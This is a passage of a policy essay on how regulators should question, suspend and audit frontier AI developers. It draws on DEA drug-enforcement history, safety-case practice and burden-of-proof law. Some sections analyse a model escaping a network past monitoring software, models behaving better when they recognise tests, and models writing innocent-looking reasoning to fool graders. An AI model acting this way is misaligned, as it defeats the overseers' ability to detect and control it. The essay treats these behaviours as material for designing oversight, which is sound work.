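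The statute did not originally define imminent danger, and courts gave the DEA a lot of latitude. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authorities Under the Controlled Substances Act to Combat the Opioid Crisis* describes one court that let the agency use a pharmacy's 2008 sales figures to justify a suspension in early 2012. The Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act, which took effect in April 2016, defined the term. The National Law Review quotes the definition as requiring "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse will occur without the suspension. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Demetra Ashley, a senior DEA official, told senators the agency had previously needed to show only that drugs were likely to leave legal channels.

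Critics blamed the law for crippling the DEA during the opioid epidemic. In an article quoted on Marquette Law School's website, John Mulrooney, a DEA administrative judge, and Katherine Legel wrote that Congress could hardly have found a more effective way to end suspensions of distributors and manufacturers.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General counted both kinds of order in its *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). The law took effect about halfway through fiscal year 2016, which began in October 2015.

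| Fiscal year | Immediate suspensions | Show-cause orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

The DEA's suspensions fell from 59 to five before the law existed, so the law cannot have caused that drop. The agency gave the Senate slightly different figures, but they follow the same pattern. Senator Orrin Hatch, who negotiated the final text, pointed out that the DEA had issued more suspensions in 2017 than in 2015.

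That does not show the law was harmless, because by 2015 the number could hardly fall further. The totals are also weak evidence about distributors. The Washington Times noted that when the Senate held its hearing in December 2017, the DEA had not suspended a distributor or manufacturer since 2012.

Two large DEA operations against pain clinics in Florida explain part of the earlier fall in suspensions. The DEA ran them between 2010 and 2012, and 65 of its 142 suspensions in those years were in that state. Outside Florida, suspensions still fell from about 26 a year in that period to about eight a year over the next five years.

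A court hearing in February 2012 probably mattered too. A federal judge temporarily blocked the suspension of Cardinal Health, one of the country's largest drug distributors, because the DEA's evidence did not show him how the company posed an imminent danger. Later that month the agency presented evidence it had left out the first time, and he allowed the suspension. According to a DEA lawyer, the judge also criticised the DEA's evidence in other cases and passed on a view that the agency was "cutting corners". The lawyer told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that he kept this in mind afterwards, and a DEA manager said suspensions began to slow after the case.

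The agency's investigators also got on badly with its lawyers and became reluctant to bring them cases. In 2015, investigators sought to suspend a California doctor after obtaining photographs and text messages indicating that the doctor was giving opioids to three addicted patients in exchange for sex. The lawyers refused to proceed because the file did not include the prescriptions or the patients' records. Federal prosecutors took the case instead, and the doctor went to prison. The lawyers may have been right about the file. But the statutory test had not changed since the years when the DEA issued dozens of suspensions, so they seem to have begun requiring more evidence before Congress raised the legal threshold.

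The new definition may have had more effect later. On 2 May 2018 the DEA suspended Morris & Dickson, a drug wholesaler in Louisiana. The company obtained a temporary restraining order, and the DEA withdrew the suspension on 18 May, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2023). The agency continued with an ordinary revocation case, which it did not decide until 2023. In 2019 another judge cancelled the suspension of a West Virginia pharmacy. The pharmacy had filled a suspicious pattern of lawful prescriptions, but the judge wrote that an "unquantified risk" of illegal drug use was not an imminent danger, as quoted in Fink's *Pharmacy Receives DEA Immediate Suspension of Registration*. It is hard to tell how much the definition contributed to either result, because the judge in the Cardinal Health case had at first objected to thin evidence even under the old wording.

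The DEA continued to act after suspensions became harder to get. Ashley testified in *Statement of Demetra Ashley* (2017) that suspensions and show-cause orders together had more than doubled since 2014. The whole increase came from show-cause orders, while suspensions fell from eight to six. Show-cause orders are slower and can leave a dangerous supplier in business for a long time. From 2010 to 2017, the head of the DEA took an average of 302 days to make a final decision after receiving a judge's recommendation.

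The DEA still uses both powers. In October 2023, it announced one immediate suspension and five show-cause orders in a single operation (DEA, 2023), and its *Diversion News* (2025) reports that DEA lawyers had issued both kinds of order, to more than 20 medical practitioners in all, in two months.

### Working out a threshold

A short calculation shows why a suspension should need more evidence than a question. Let p be the probability that a developer has broken a safety rule, and H the harm that the breach will cause if nobody intervenes. A measure costs c, counting the costs to the developer, its customers and the regulator, and has a probability d of averting the harm. On average, the measure prevents harm worth p × d × H, so it is worth taking when

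p × d × H > c, or p > c/(dH).

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the harm, H, would cost $400 million. A detailed question costs $2 million, mostly in staff and lawyers' time, and averts the harm half the time because some developers fix a problem once somebody asks about it. The regulator should ask when the probability of harm, p, is above 2/(0.5 × 400), or 1 per cent. Suspending the model costs $100 million and averts the harm nine times in ten, so it is worth doing when p is above 100/(0.9 × 400), or 27.8 per cent.

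Suppose also that developers are in breach in 0.5 per cent of cases. Questioning a developer at random is then worth $1 million on average, so the regulator should not do it with a question that costs $2 million. A question that worked as well and cost less than $1 million would be worth asking every developer. This is a good argument for letting regulators send short, standard requests without first suspecting a breach.

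Now the regulator sees a warning sign that appears in 60 per cent of breaches and 5 per cent of compliant cases. Of 200,000 cases, 1,000 would be breaches, 600 of them with the sign, and 199,000 would be compliant, 9,950 of them with the sign. A case with the sign would therefore have a 5.7 per cent chance of being a breach (600 out of 10,550). That is enough to justify the detailed question but far too low to justify a suspension.

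Suppose the regulator demands an explanation in all 10,550 cases, and 70 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of compliant developers give an unsatisfactory answer. Those answers come from 420 violators and 995 compliant developers, so the probability of a breach after an unsatisfactory answer is 29.7 per cent, just above the threshold for suspension. Seven in ten of the developers that the regulator would suspend have done nothing wrong. The suspensions are justified only because the harm from a breach is four times the cost of a suspension.

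The result depends heavily on how many compliant developers fail to answer well. If 20 per cent of them do, the probability of a breach reaches only 17.4 per cent, and the regulator should not suspend. In this example, suspension is justified only if that share is below about 11 per cent. A vague question can easily push it higher. If a regulator asks a developer to "describe your approach to testing", a careful company may send a general document that looks evasive, while a careless company with a good communications team may send something impressive. If only half of the violators answered badly, the probability would reach 23.2 per cent, again too low for a suspension. A request for the dated log of every test on a named model distinguishes compliant developers from violators much better, because a developer that ran the tests can usually send the log and one that did not would have to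 forge it.

The calculation also assumes that a question can avert harm by itself. Davis-Besse gives some reason to doubt this, since the reactor's operator made no good offer during months of questions until the NRC drafted an order. If the answer only helps the regulator decide whether to suspend, the suspensions that follow bad answers in the example would produce a net benefit of about $0.9 million per question asked. The question costs $2 million, so it would not be worth asking.

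The regulator can solve this problem with a cheaper measure. Suppose it could ban staff from using the model until they had completed the missing tests, at a cost of $20 million, and that the ban would avert the harm eight times in ten. The threshold for the ban is 6.25 per cent, so the warning sign alone would still not quite justify it, but a bad answer easily would. The question would then be worth about $10 million. Asking is more useful to regulators when they can follow it with a measure milder than a full suspension.

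The formula is least useful where the possible harm is catastrophic. If H were $40 billion instead of $400 million, the threshold for suspension would fall to 0.28 per cent. This is below the 0.5 per cent starting point, so under the formula the regulator should suspend every developer without any evidence. Somebody who put H at $400 million would find this absurd, and the formula cannot be used to decide which value of H is right. Nobody has good figures for the other quantities either, because there are few frontier developers and few known breaches. The formula is better for comparing measures than for deciding whether a particular developer has crossed a threshold.

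The warning sign and the bad answer may not be independent evidence. A developer that keeps poor records may show the sign and answer badly for the same reason, even though its staff ran every test. The bad answer then adds less than the calculation suggests. Companies also change their behaviour once they know what regulators look for, so a sign that used to appear in 60 per cent of breaches may become much rarer.

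The formula does help answer whether the drug law should have required more evidence to suspend a national distributor than a single doctor. The law applied the same test to both. Hatch said he wanted to protect patients' access to painkillers, and suspending a distributor can cut off many more patients, so c is larger. But a careless distributor can also supply many more addicts, so H is larger too. A company's size is therefore not in itself a reason to require more evidence.

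### Five triggers for AI developers

A regulator that can request information without suspicion does not need any of the triggers below to do so. They would still help it decide whom to ask, and some could support a stronger measure.

| Trigger | A precise first question | What the trigger supports on its own |
|---|---|---|
| A whistleblower's report | Who approved this use of the model, and when? | A request, or an inspection if documents support the report |
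| Unexplained computing use | Which models did staff train or run on these machines? | A request |
| A missing test | Where is the log of the test that the policy requires? | A request, then a show-cause order if the developer produces no log |
| A late incident report | When did any employee first connect the incident with the company's model? | A request, and a penalty for lateness if the law sets a deadline |
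| A changed safety policy | Which models pass the new rule but would have failed the old one? | A request |

Whistleblowers' reports vary most in strength. An employee who hands over messages in which managers agreed to skip a test gives the regulator something like the sufficiently serious indications that EU courts require for an inspection, unlike someone who posts anonymously that "they don't test anything". Even an honest employee may know only part of what happened. Given what happened in the French supermarket case, officials should record what they hear from the start. The developer may be able to work out who talked from a very precise question. Asking for all test logs from a longer period, or asking several developers the same question, would help protect the source.

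Unexplained computing use is weak evidence of a breach because frontier developers use enormous amounts of computing power every day for legitimate work. The regulator would see a pattern that looks odd but consists entirely of lawful acts, much as the DEA did with the West Virginia pharmacy. Yet a developer should be able to explain the use easily, since it has to know what its machines are doing in order to schedule and pay for them. If it can't, that is much more worrying than the original pattern.

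A missing test is the strongest of the five, provided that the developer had a duty to run the test and keep a record, because nearly all compliant developers should then be able to produce the record. But a record that is missing from the regulator's files may still exist in the developer's, so the regulator should ask for it first. If the developer doesn't provide it, the case resembles those covered by the serious doubt test for electricity companies, because the regulator has identified a specific gap and the developer is the party that can fill it. That should be enough for a show-cause order that proposes a narrow ban. It would probably not meet a legal test like the DEA's, because a missing result leaves it unknown whether there is an immediate threat.

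If the law sets a deadline, a late incident report is a breach, and the regulator can usually prove it from the dates. Lateness is much weaker evidence that the developer was hiding something, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to discover some of their own incidents. A regulator should distinguish a company that knew and waited from one that did not know, and ask the second why nobody noticed sooner. If it treated every old incident as grounds for a severe measure, developers would have less reason to search their records, and the incidents that Anthropic found by searching might never have become known.

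Developers revise their safety policies for various reasons, and many revisions make a policy stricter or clearer. But the timing can make a change more suspicious. If a developer removes a test from its policy two weeks before releasing a model that had just failed it, the regulator has good reason to ask for the results and for the messages about the change. Without such timing, the regulator should ask only why the policy changed. The old and new versions are often public, so the regulator can compare them before contacting the company.

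Several weak triggers can add up to a strong case, but only if they come from different sources. If the employee in the invented example also supplied the computing records, the regulator has only one source and should be more cautious than if a cloud company had supplied them.

Regulators also have to decide whether to publish their triggers. Under an executive order of June 2026, American developers can voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release so that officials can review them. The White House has said it will keep the review framework secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects that developers do not know which capabilities bring a model under review or what standard of evidence officials apply. She argues that a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government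 will review it. Officials could publish the triggers and keep their testing methods secret, as they have long done with export controls on encryption.

De Mooy would allow computing power as an initial screen, but not as a measure of risk. She warns that developers can plan a training run to stay just under a threshold, and that cheap additional training can later change what a model can do. Avoidance is also the main drawback of publishing triggers, but how much it matters depends on the trigger. A developer that wants to avoid the missing-test trigger has to run the test and keep the log, which is what the regulator wants. But a developer that knows exactly what pattern of computing use will attract attention might split a training run between several suppliers. A regulator could reasonably announce that it monitors computing use without disclosing the pattern it looks for.

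## What counts as an adequate explanation

An adequate explanation contains a claim, the evidence for it, the reasoning that connects the two, and the doubts that remain. "We take testing seriously" is useless as a claim because no record could contradict it. The developer in the invented example could instead claim that its team finished all six tests in the policy on 2 March and that staff first used the model on 9 March. The evidence would be dated logs of both events.

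The reasoning is easy to leave out, because the people who write an answer usually believe it already. Suppose the logs show that the team tested the model on 2 March, but the version that staff used had gone through another week of training. The developer has to explain why the test results still apply to that version. FirstEnergy had a similar gap at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where it relied on photographs from old inspections.

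An adequate explanation also includes the developer's doubts about its evidence. For example, one of six tests may have crashed halfway, and the team may have counted the partial result. If the developer discloses this, the regulator can ask it to rerun that test instead of all six. Developers will disclose such doubts only if regulators treat a disclosed doubt more leniently than a hidden one.

### Evidence before the claim

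American advertising law has a modest standard for evidence. Pfizer advertised Un-Burn, a sunburn remedy, by claiming that it anaesthetised nerves in the skin and relieved pain fast. The company had not run proper scientific tests of the product first and relied on what doctors already knew about the ingredients. In its 1972 decision, the FTC announced that a company acts unfairly if it makes a factual claim about a product without a "reasonable basis". What counts as reasonable depends on how specific the claim is, what the product is, how much harm a false claim could do, how much customers rely on the claim, and how easily the company could get evidence.

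Pfizer won because the FTC's staff had not shown that the company lacked a reasonable basis for its claims. But the rule survived, and its most useful feature is that a company must have its evidence before it advertises. A company that advertises on a guess breaks the rule even if the guess turns out to be right. In a 1984 policy statement, the FTC added that a company that claims a particular level of support, such as by saying "tests prove", must have at least that much.

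If a developer announced that its new model had resisted 99 per cent of attacks, a rule like this would require it to have the test results and a list of the attacks on file that day. The developer could not commission the tests after a regulator asked. It would not have to prove that the model was safe, and the rule would not apply to a developer that made no claims.

### The safety case

A safety case is a more demanding kind of explanation. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases spread through industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics at the time complained that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to think about safety as a whole.

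*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety case would involve for frontier developers. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. The case has to set an objective, argue that the system meets it, supply evidence for the argument, and state the conditions under which the argument holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so the developer has to persuade the decision-maker that it is safe.

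A developer has to argue that the resulting risk is acceptable, so a list of completed tests would not be enough. A developer that had fully followed its own safety policy would still have to explain why following that policy keeps the risk acceptable.

In a sample case that Buhl and colleagues present only as an illustration, a model poses an unacceptable risk if it has at least a one in ten million chance a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The sample developer argues that its model isn't capable enough to do this. Experts decide which capabilities would be dangerous, and tests show that the model lacks them, with a margin for improvements over the next year. The developer has to write a new case if it adds more than 10 per cent to the model's original training. No test could measure a risk of one in ten million directly, so the argument depends almost entirely on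 whether the experts chose the right capabilities.

They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Critics say safety cases give false assurance because a good one is hard to write and review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds significant limitations in the cases that AI researchers have proposed so far and draws lessons from older industries.

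### A short case for the invented developer

Suppose the regulator has banned internal use of the untested model, and the developer has now run the tests and wants the ban lifted. A safety case cannot excuse the eight weeks, but it can support using the model from now on. A very short one might read like this:

| Part | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | Research staff will give this version of the model 50,000 coding tasks over 90 days, on a network with no internet access. Any further training ends the case. |
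| Objective | The chance that the model gets into an outside computer in that time is no more than 1 per cent. |
| Argument | The model rarely tries to leave the network. If it tries, monitoring software usually stops it. If the software misses the attempt, the network's defences block it. |
| Evidence | The model made no attempt in 3,000 test tasks. The software caught 285 of 300 staged attempts. Outside testers tried 60 ways out of the network, and none worked. |
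| Doubts | The model may recognise tests. Staged attempts may be easier to catch than real ones. An attempt that fools the software may also get past the network's defences. |

This looks respectable, but the evidence doesn't reach the objective. If something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate p could still be as high as the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

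(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3,000 clean test tasks are compatible with the model attempting to escape in up to 0.1 per cent of tasks, so it might make 50 attempts in 50,000 tasks. The detection software missed 5 per cent of the staged attempts, so it might miss 2.5 of those 50. The 60 failed escape routes are compatible with a success rate of up to 3/60, or 5 per cent, which gives 0.125 expected escapes. The evidence is therefore compatible with a chance of about 12 per cent that at least one attempt succeeds, compared with an objective of 1 per cent.

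The developer could narrow the scope to 4,000 tasks, which lowers the figure to 4 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. Or it could keep the 50,000 tasks and have the outside testers try about 750 ways out instead of 60. Either change would fix the calculation, but the calculation assumes that the software and the network are independent barriers, and the last doubt in the table is that they may not be. A reviewer should want a test in which the attackers have to get past both at once.

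### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that leaking or overflowing fuel had probably reached a hot-air pipe, and that a careful safety case would have caught the danger.

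Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for about 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE handed over its work with more than 40 per cent of the hazards still open and more than 30 per cent unclassified, and the ministry's team did not realise this. QinetiQ's staff approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave proposed calling safety cases "risk cases", and wanted them to be short and easy to understand.

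After several models that caused no trouble, an AI developer could decide that the next one is safe before testing it. Its staff might, for example, think the model too similar to its predecessor to need testing. A reviewer can check for this mistake by asking the team what test result would have made them conclude that the model was unsafe. If nobody can name one, the team had probably decided before it tested.

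### Practice in late 2026

OpenAI published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it does not claim to have them yet.

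IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the documentation, and that each could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. This automatic pause would have been useful in June, although on-call staff did look at the alert and let the test continue. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines include tamper-proof storage for records of what agents did, but do not cover using or releasing a model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards at those later stages.

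According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also call for written dissents before a run and a list of the remaining risks. He considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but he doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, and he worries about relying on a list of known risks. He would also count a model's attempt at something forbidden as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He is right, because a company that records only successful escapes loses most of its evidence about how often its models try.

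Written dissents are a good remedy for the Nimrod problem because they require someone to argue that the system is dangerous. The vetoes are a weaker remedy because the managers who hold them all work for the company and can sign without reading, as QinetiQ's staff did.

Anthropic already publishes risk reports that resemble safety cases, and METR reviews some of them. METR's *Featured Research* lists unpaid reviews of three such reports between October 2025 and May 2026.

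More recently, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's published figures come from internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. If only the company can tell when it has reached a threshold, the regulator still has to take the company's word for it. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

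### What silence reveals

A developer may decline to answer. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that silence can be as informative as an answer. Suppose every developer has tested what share of attacks its safeguards block, the possible results are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, and all five are equally likely. If a developer says nothing, the regulator might assume the average, 50. Developers with 75 or 100 would then disclose their results, because they are above that average. The average among the rest is 25, so a developer with 50 discloses too. The average among those still silent is then 12.5, so a developer with 25 also discloses. Only those with 0 stay silent, and the regulator can treat silence as a result of 0.

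The reasoning holds only if the regulator knows that the developer has a result, can check it, and draws the inference. In addition, publishing itself must not burden the developer, and the developer must want to look as safe as possible.

For AI developers, the first condition is the least likely to hold. Suppose that half of them never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't, and that their safeguards are average. Developers whose safeguards blocked 0 or 25 per cent of attacks can then stay silent and be mistaken for developers that never tested. Silent developers' safeguards block about 39 per cent of attacks on average, so a developer with a result of 25 per cent looks better by staying silent. Because developers can credibly claim not to know their results, they have less reason to test. A duty to run the test and keep the log would prevent them from using that excuse.

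A developer with excellent safeguards may also keep quiet because publishing a detailed account would help attackers or competitors. The regulator can reduce that risk by accepting the answer in confidence. If the developer still doesn't answer, its silence is again grounds for suspicion.

### When proof can keep bad providers out

Even when every company has to answer, some will try to pass without being safe. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) asked which rules a regulator can enforce by making providers prove that they comply. In their model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on how its AI performs in tests. The regulator wants every provider that breaks the rule to expect a loss and stay out, and every provider that follows it to expect a profit and enter.

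Their main theorem is that such a scheme exists if and only if any random mixture of failing behaviours also fails. (Borderline cases must count as failing too.)

Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse more than 70 per cent of dangerous requests about hacking and more than 70 per cent of those about biological weapons. Model A refuses every hacking request but only half of the biological ones, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A provider then flips a coin for each pair of requests to decide which model answers. Its service refuses 75 per cent of each kind and passes, although neither model has improved.

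Suppose the fee is $15 million and the value of a licence depends on the answers to one such pair. To keep out A and B, the regulator must ensure that no licence is worth more than $15 million on average to either of them. The coin-flipping service is A half the time and B half the time, so no licence is worth more than that to the service either, and it stays out even though it satisfies the rule. Any licence valuable enough to bring the service in would be worth more than $15 million on average to A or B, so that model would come in too.

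Whether the coin-flipping service deserves to pass is debatable, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon could keep asking until the coin chose model A. Still, the example shows a problem with checklists in which failing any one test means failing overall. Mixtures of failing models can often pass them.

A regulator can avoid the problem by setting a single test, such as an average refusal rate above 80 per cent. A, B and the mixture all average 75 per cent and fail. But a model that refused every hacking request and 65 per cent of the biological ones would average 82.5 per cent and pass, despite failing the original rule. Alternatively, the regulator can treat every mixture of failing models as failing, but this shuts out some providers that comply.

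Singh and colleagues also tried this kind of licence on a bird-recognition task, with the rule that a model should not rely on a photograph's background. One model largely followed this rule, and its licence grew to the maximum value of 250. The other model never earned back its fee of 15.

The theorem is less of an obstacle when the regulator has plenty of evidence. With thousands of independent answers, it could probably distinguish the coin-flipping service from both models, unless the provider flipped the coin once for the whole test. A more serious limitation is that providers in the theoretical model stay out because they know how their own systems behave.

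### When the developer does not know

Developers often lack the knowledge that an adequate explanation requires. Anthropic's first search of its records missed an incident, and OpenAI took more than a week to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Outside investigators had the same difficulty. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers had six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

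An honest answer to "how many incidents were there?" has to include an estimate of how many the search missed. One way to get it is to plant some invented incidents in the records and count how many the search finds. Another is to run two separate searches and compare them. Suppose the first finds 12 incidents, the second finds 10, and 8 appear in both. The second search found 8 of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all incidents, there were about 15 in total, because 10 is two-thirds of 15. The two searches found 14 between them, so about one is probably still missing.

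This works only if the searches are independent. If both used the same AI model to read transcripts, they would tend to miss the same incidents, and the estimate would be too low.

### When tests and written reasoning mislead

A developer can know what its tests found and still be wrong about the model. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing tests had not captured those failures. Staff suspended access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and then restored access for some users.

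A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend measuring how often this happens and stopping if it happens too often. An answer that relies on tests should report that figure. In the invented safety case, the 3,000 clean tasks would be much weaker evidence if the model had written in 2,000 of them that it was probably being tested.

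Anthropic had to withdraw an explanation that relied on a model's written reasoning, which can be persuasive because it seems to admit or deny wrongdoing. The guidelines advise developers not to let automated graders see a model's reasoning during training. If graders penalized suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to write innocent ones and act as before. A developer can treat the written reasoning as a clue and test it with an experiment. For example, if the model wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, staff can repeat the task with clear signs that the systems are real and see whether the model stops.

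### What auditors need to see

To check the hypothetical developer's answer, an auditor would need the original logs, kept in storage that staff cannot edit, and records of computing use to compare them with. The auditor should choose which logs to examine and be able to rerun a test on the same version of the model. The auditor would also need the messages in which managers approved the model's use, and private conversations with the people who ran the tests. Finally, the auditor must be free to report publicly that the developer withheld something, so that others can take the refusal into account.

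OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) meet some of these conditions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and may talk with researchers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for disputes and conflicts of interest.

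Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not attempted to do so during internal use. These claims could be used directly in a safety case. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is probably the most valuable term in the agreement.

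The limits are serious, though. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception, and thezvi adds that Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which an auditor in the invented case would have to check first.

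### Public or private reviewers

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared auditing in nine other regimes to work out who should review advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most important safety tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings, because the risks are large, the information is sensitive and checking developers' claims is costly. Private firms, under public oversight, could review security and management and run tests that only require asking a model questions. Governments would need many staff for this, possibly hundreds in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

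The division is sensible, but private reviewers need more than general oversight, because who pays them affects how honestly they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

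Few people can judge whether a model would deceive its developer, which is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. Assigning assessors to developers at random would mean little with only four or five qualified organisations, but paying them from a central fund and rechecking their work would still be practical. METR takes no payment for its reviews, which removes one source of pressure, but like the other assessors it depends on developers for access. If a regulator could order developers to give access, they could not punish a critical reviewer by withdrawing it.

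## Legal and moral objections to moving the burden

The argument for making a developer explain itself before anyone has proved a breach rests on four premises:

1. The developer knows more about its own conduct than the regulator does.
2. It can explain that conduct more cheaply than the regulator can reconstruct it.
3. It creates the risk, and does so for its own gain.
4. If the regulator discovers a breach late, nobody may be able to undo the harm.

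Once a regulator has a specific reason to doubt a developer's safety conduct, the developer should have to explain that conduct and should face consequences if it can't.

The first premise is true of records, but it doesn't justify moving the burden on its own. A burglary suspect also knows better than the police where he was that night, yet the prosecution still has to prove its case. In Schaffer v. Weast (2005), the parents of a boy with learning disabilities disputed the teaching plan that a Maryland school district had offered him. The evidence was close, and the parents argued that the district should carry the burden of persuasion because it knew more. The US Supreme Court disagreed, pointing out that the law already let parents see the school's records and get an independent evaluation. By the same reasoning, a regulator that knows less than a developer would normally request the information.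 It needs to put a heavier burden on the developer only if the records are missing or the developer won't hand them over.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the main task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. That goal also calls for information more than for a rule about which side loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

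A developer can answer narrow questions, such as who approved a model, far more easily than an outsider can. Broader questions can take far more work, even for the developer. Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts to count its own incidents. A regulator that doesn't pay for the answers also has little reason to stop asking. Malgieri and Pasquale observe that developers often have vastly more resources than the authorities that monitor them. This is a reason to make large developers, but not small ones, bear the cost of answering.

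The third premise is a good reason to make developers pay for inquiries and any damage they cause, but it is not evidence that a particular developer broke a rule. Airlines also create risks for profit, and most flights comply with regulations.

The fourth argument is the strongest, since a developer can't recover stolen model weights once they have been copied. But it supports acting early, which a regulator can do by imposing a temporary ban while the developer completes the missing tests. It doesn't show that the developer should also be liable for a fine when the evidence is evenly balanced. A mistaken suspension can be hard to undo too, if customers leave and don't return.

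Together, the premises make a good case for giving developers a duty to answer and to produce records. They make a weaker case for placing the burden of persuasion on developers, except where a developer is missing a record it had a duty to keep.

### Presumed guilt

Critics object that a company should be presumed innocent until someone proves otherwise. European human rights law protects that principle but allows some presumptions against the accused, even in criminal cases.

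In July 1979, Amosi Salabiaku went to a Paris airport to collect a parcel of food from Zaire. He left with an unclaimed trunk, in which customs officers found 10 kilograms of cannabis. Two days later, a parcel with his name on it, containing only food, turned up in Brussels. A French appeal court gave him the benefit of the doubt on the charge of importing drugs, but upheld his conviction for the customs offence of smuggling. French law presumed that anyone possessing contraband was liable, and he had to pay 100,000 francs.

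In Salabiaku v France (1988), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. It held that states must keep presumptions "within reasonable limits" that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. The French courts had considered the evidence and could have acquitted Salabiaku if he had shown that he could not have avoided the offence.

The US Supreme Court was stricter in Speiser v. Randall (1958). California gave veterans a property tax exemption if they declared that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force, but they also had to persuade the tax authorities that this was true. Lawrence Speiser refused to sign the declaration. The Court accepted that taxpayers usually have to prove that they qualify for an exemption, but held that the state could not put this burden on them when free speech was at stake. It reasoned that people who have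 to prove that their speech is lawful will avoid saying some lawful things.

A developer under a similar burden would also avoid some lawful conduct. If it runs an extra test before using a model, society loses some research time and may gain some safety. This loss is much smaller than the one the Court feared in Speiser. The precedent would matter more if a regulator made a developer prove that its model's political answers were acceptable.

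Both cases concerned people who faced a punishment or the loss of a tax benefit. A ban on using a model until someone tests it is a protective measure, and a regulator can impose it without finding anyone guilty. A fine is harder to separate from criminal punishment. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a penalty is criminal by looking at its severity and the nature of the offence, whatever national law calls the offence. In 2011, it treated a €6 million competition fine on the Italian company Menarini as criminal. The AI Act allows much larger fines, so the Commission would have a weak case for fining a developer merely for failing to disprove a breach.

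### Answers that incriminate

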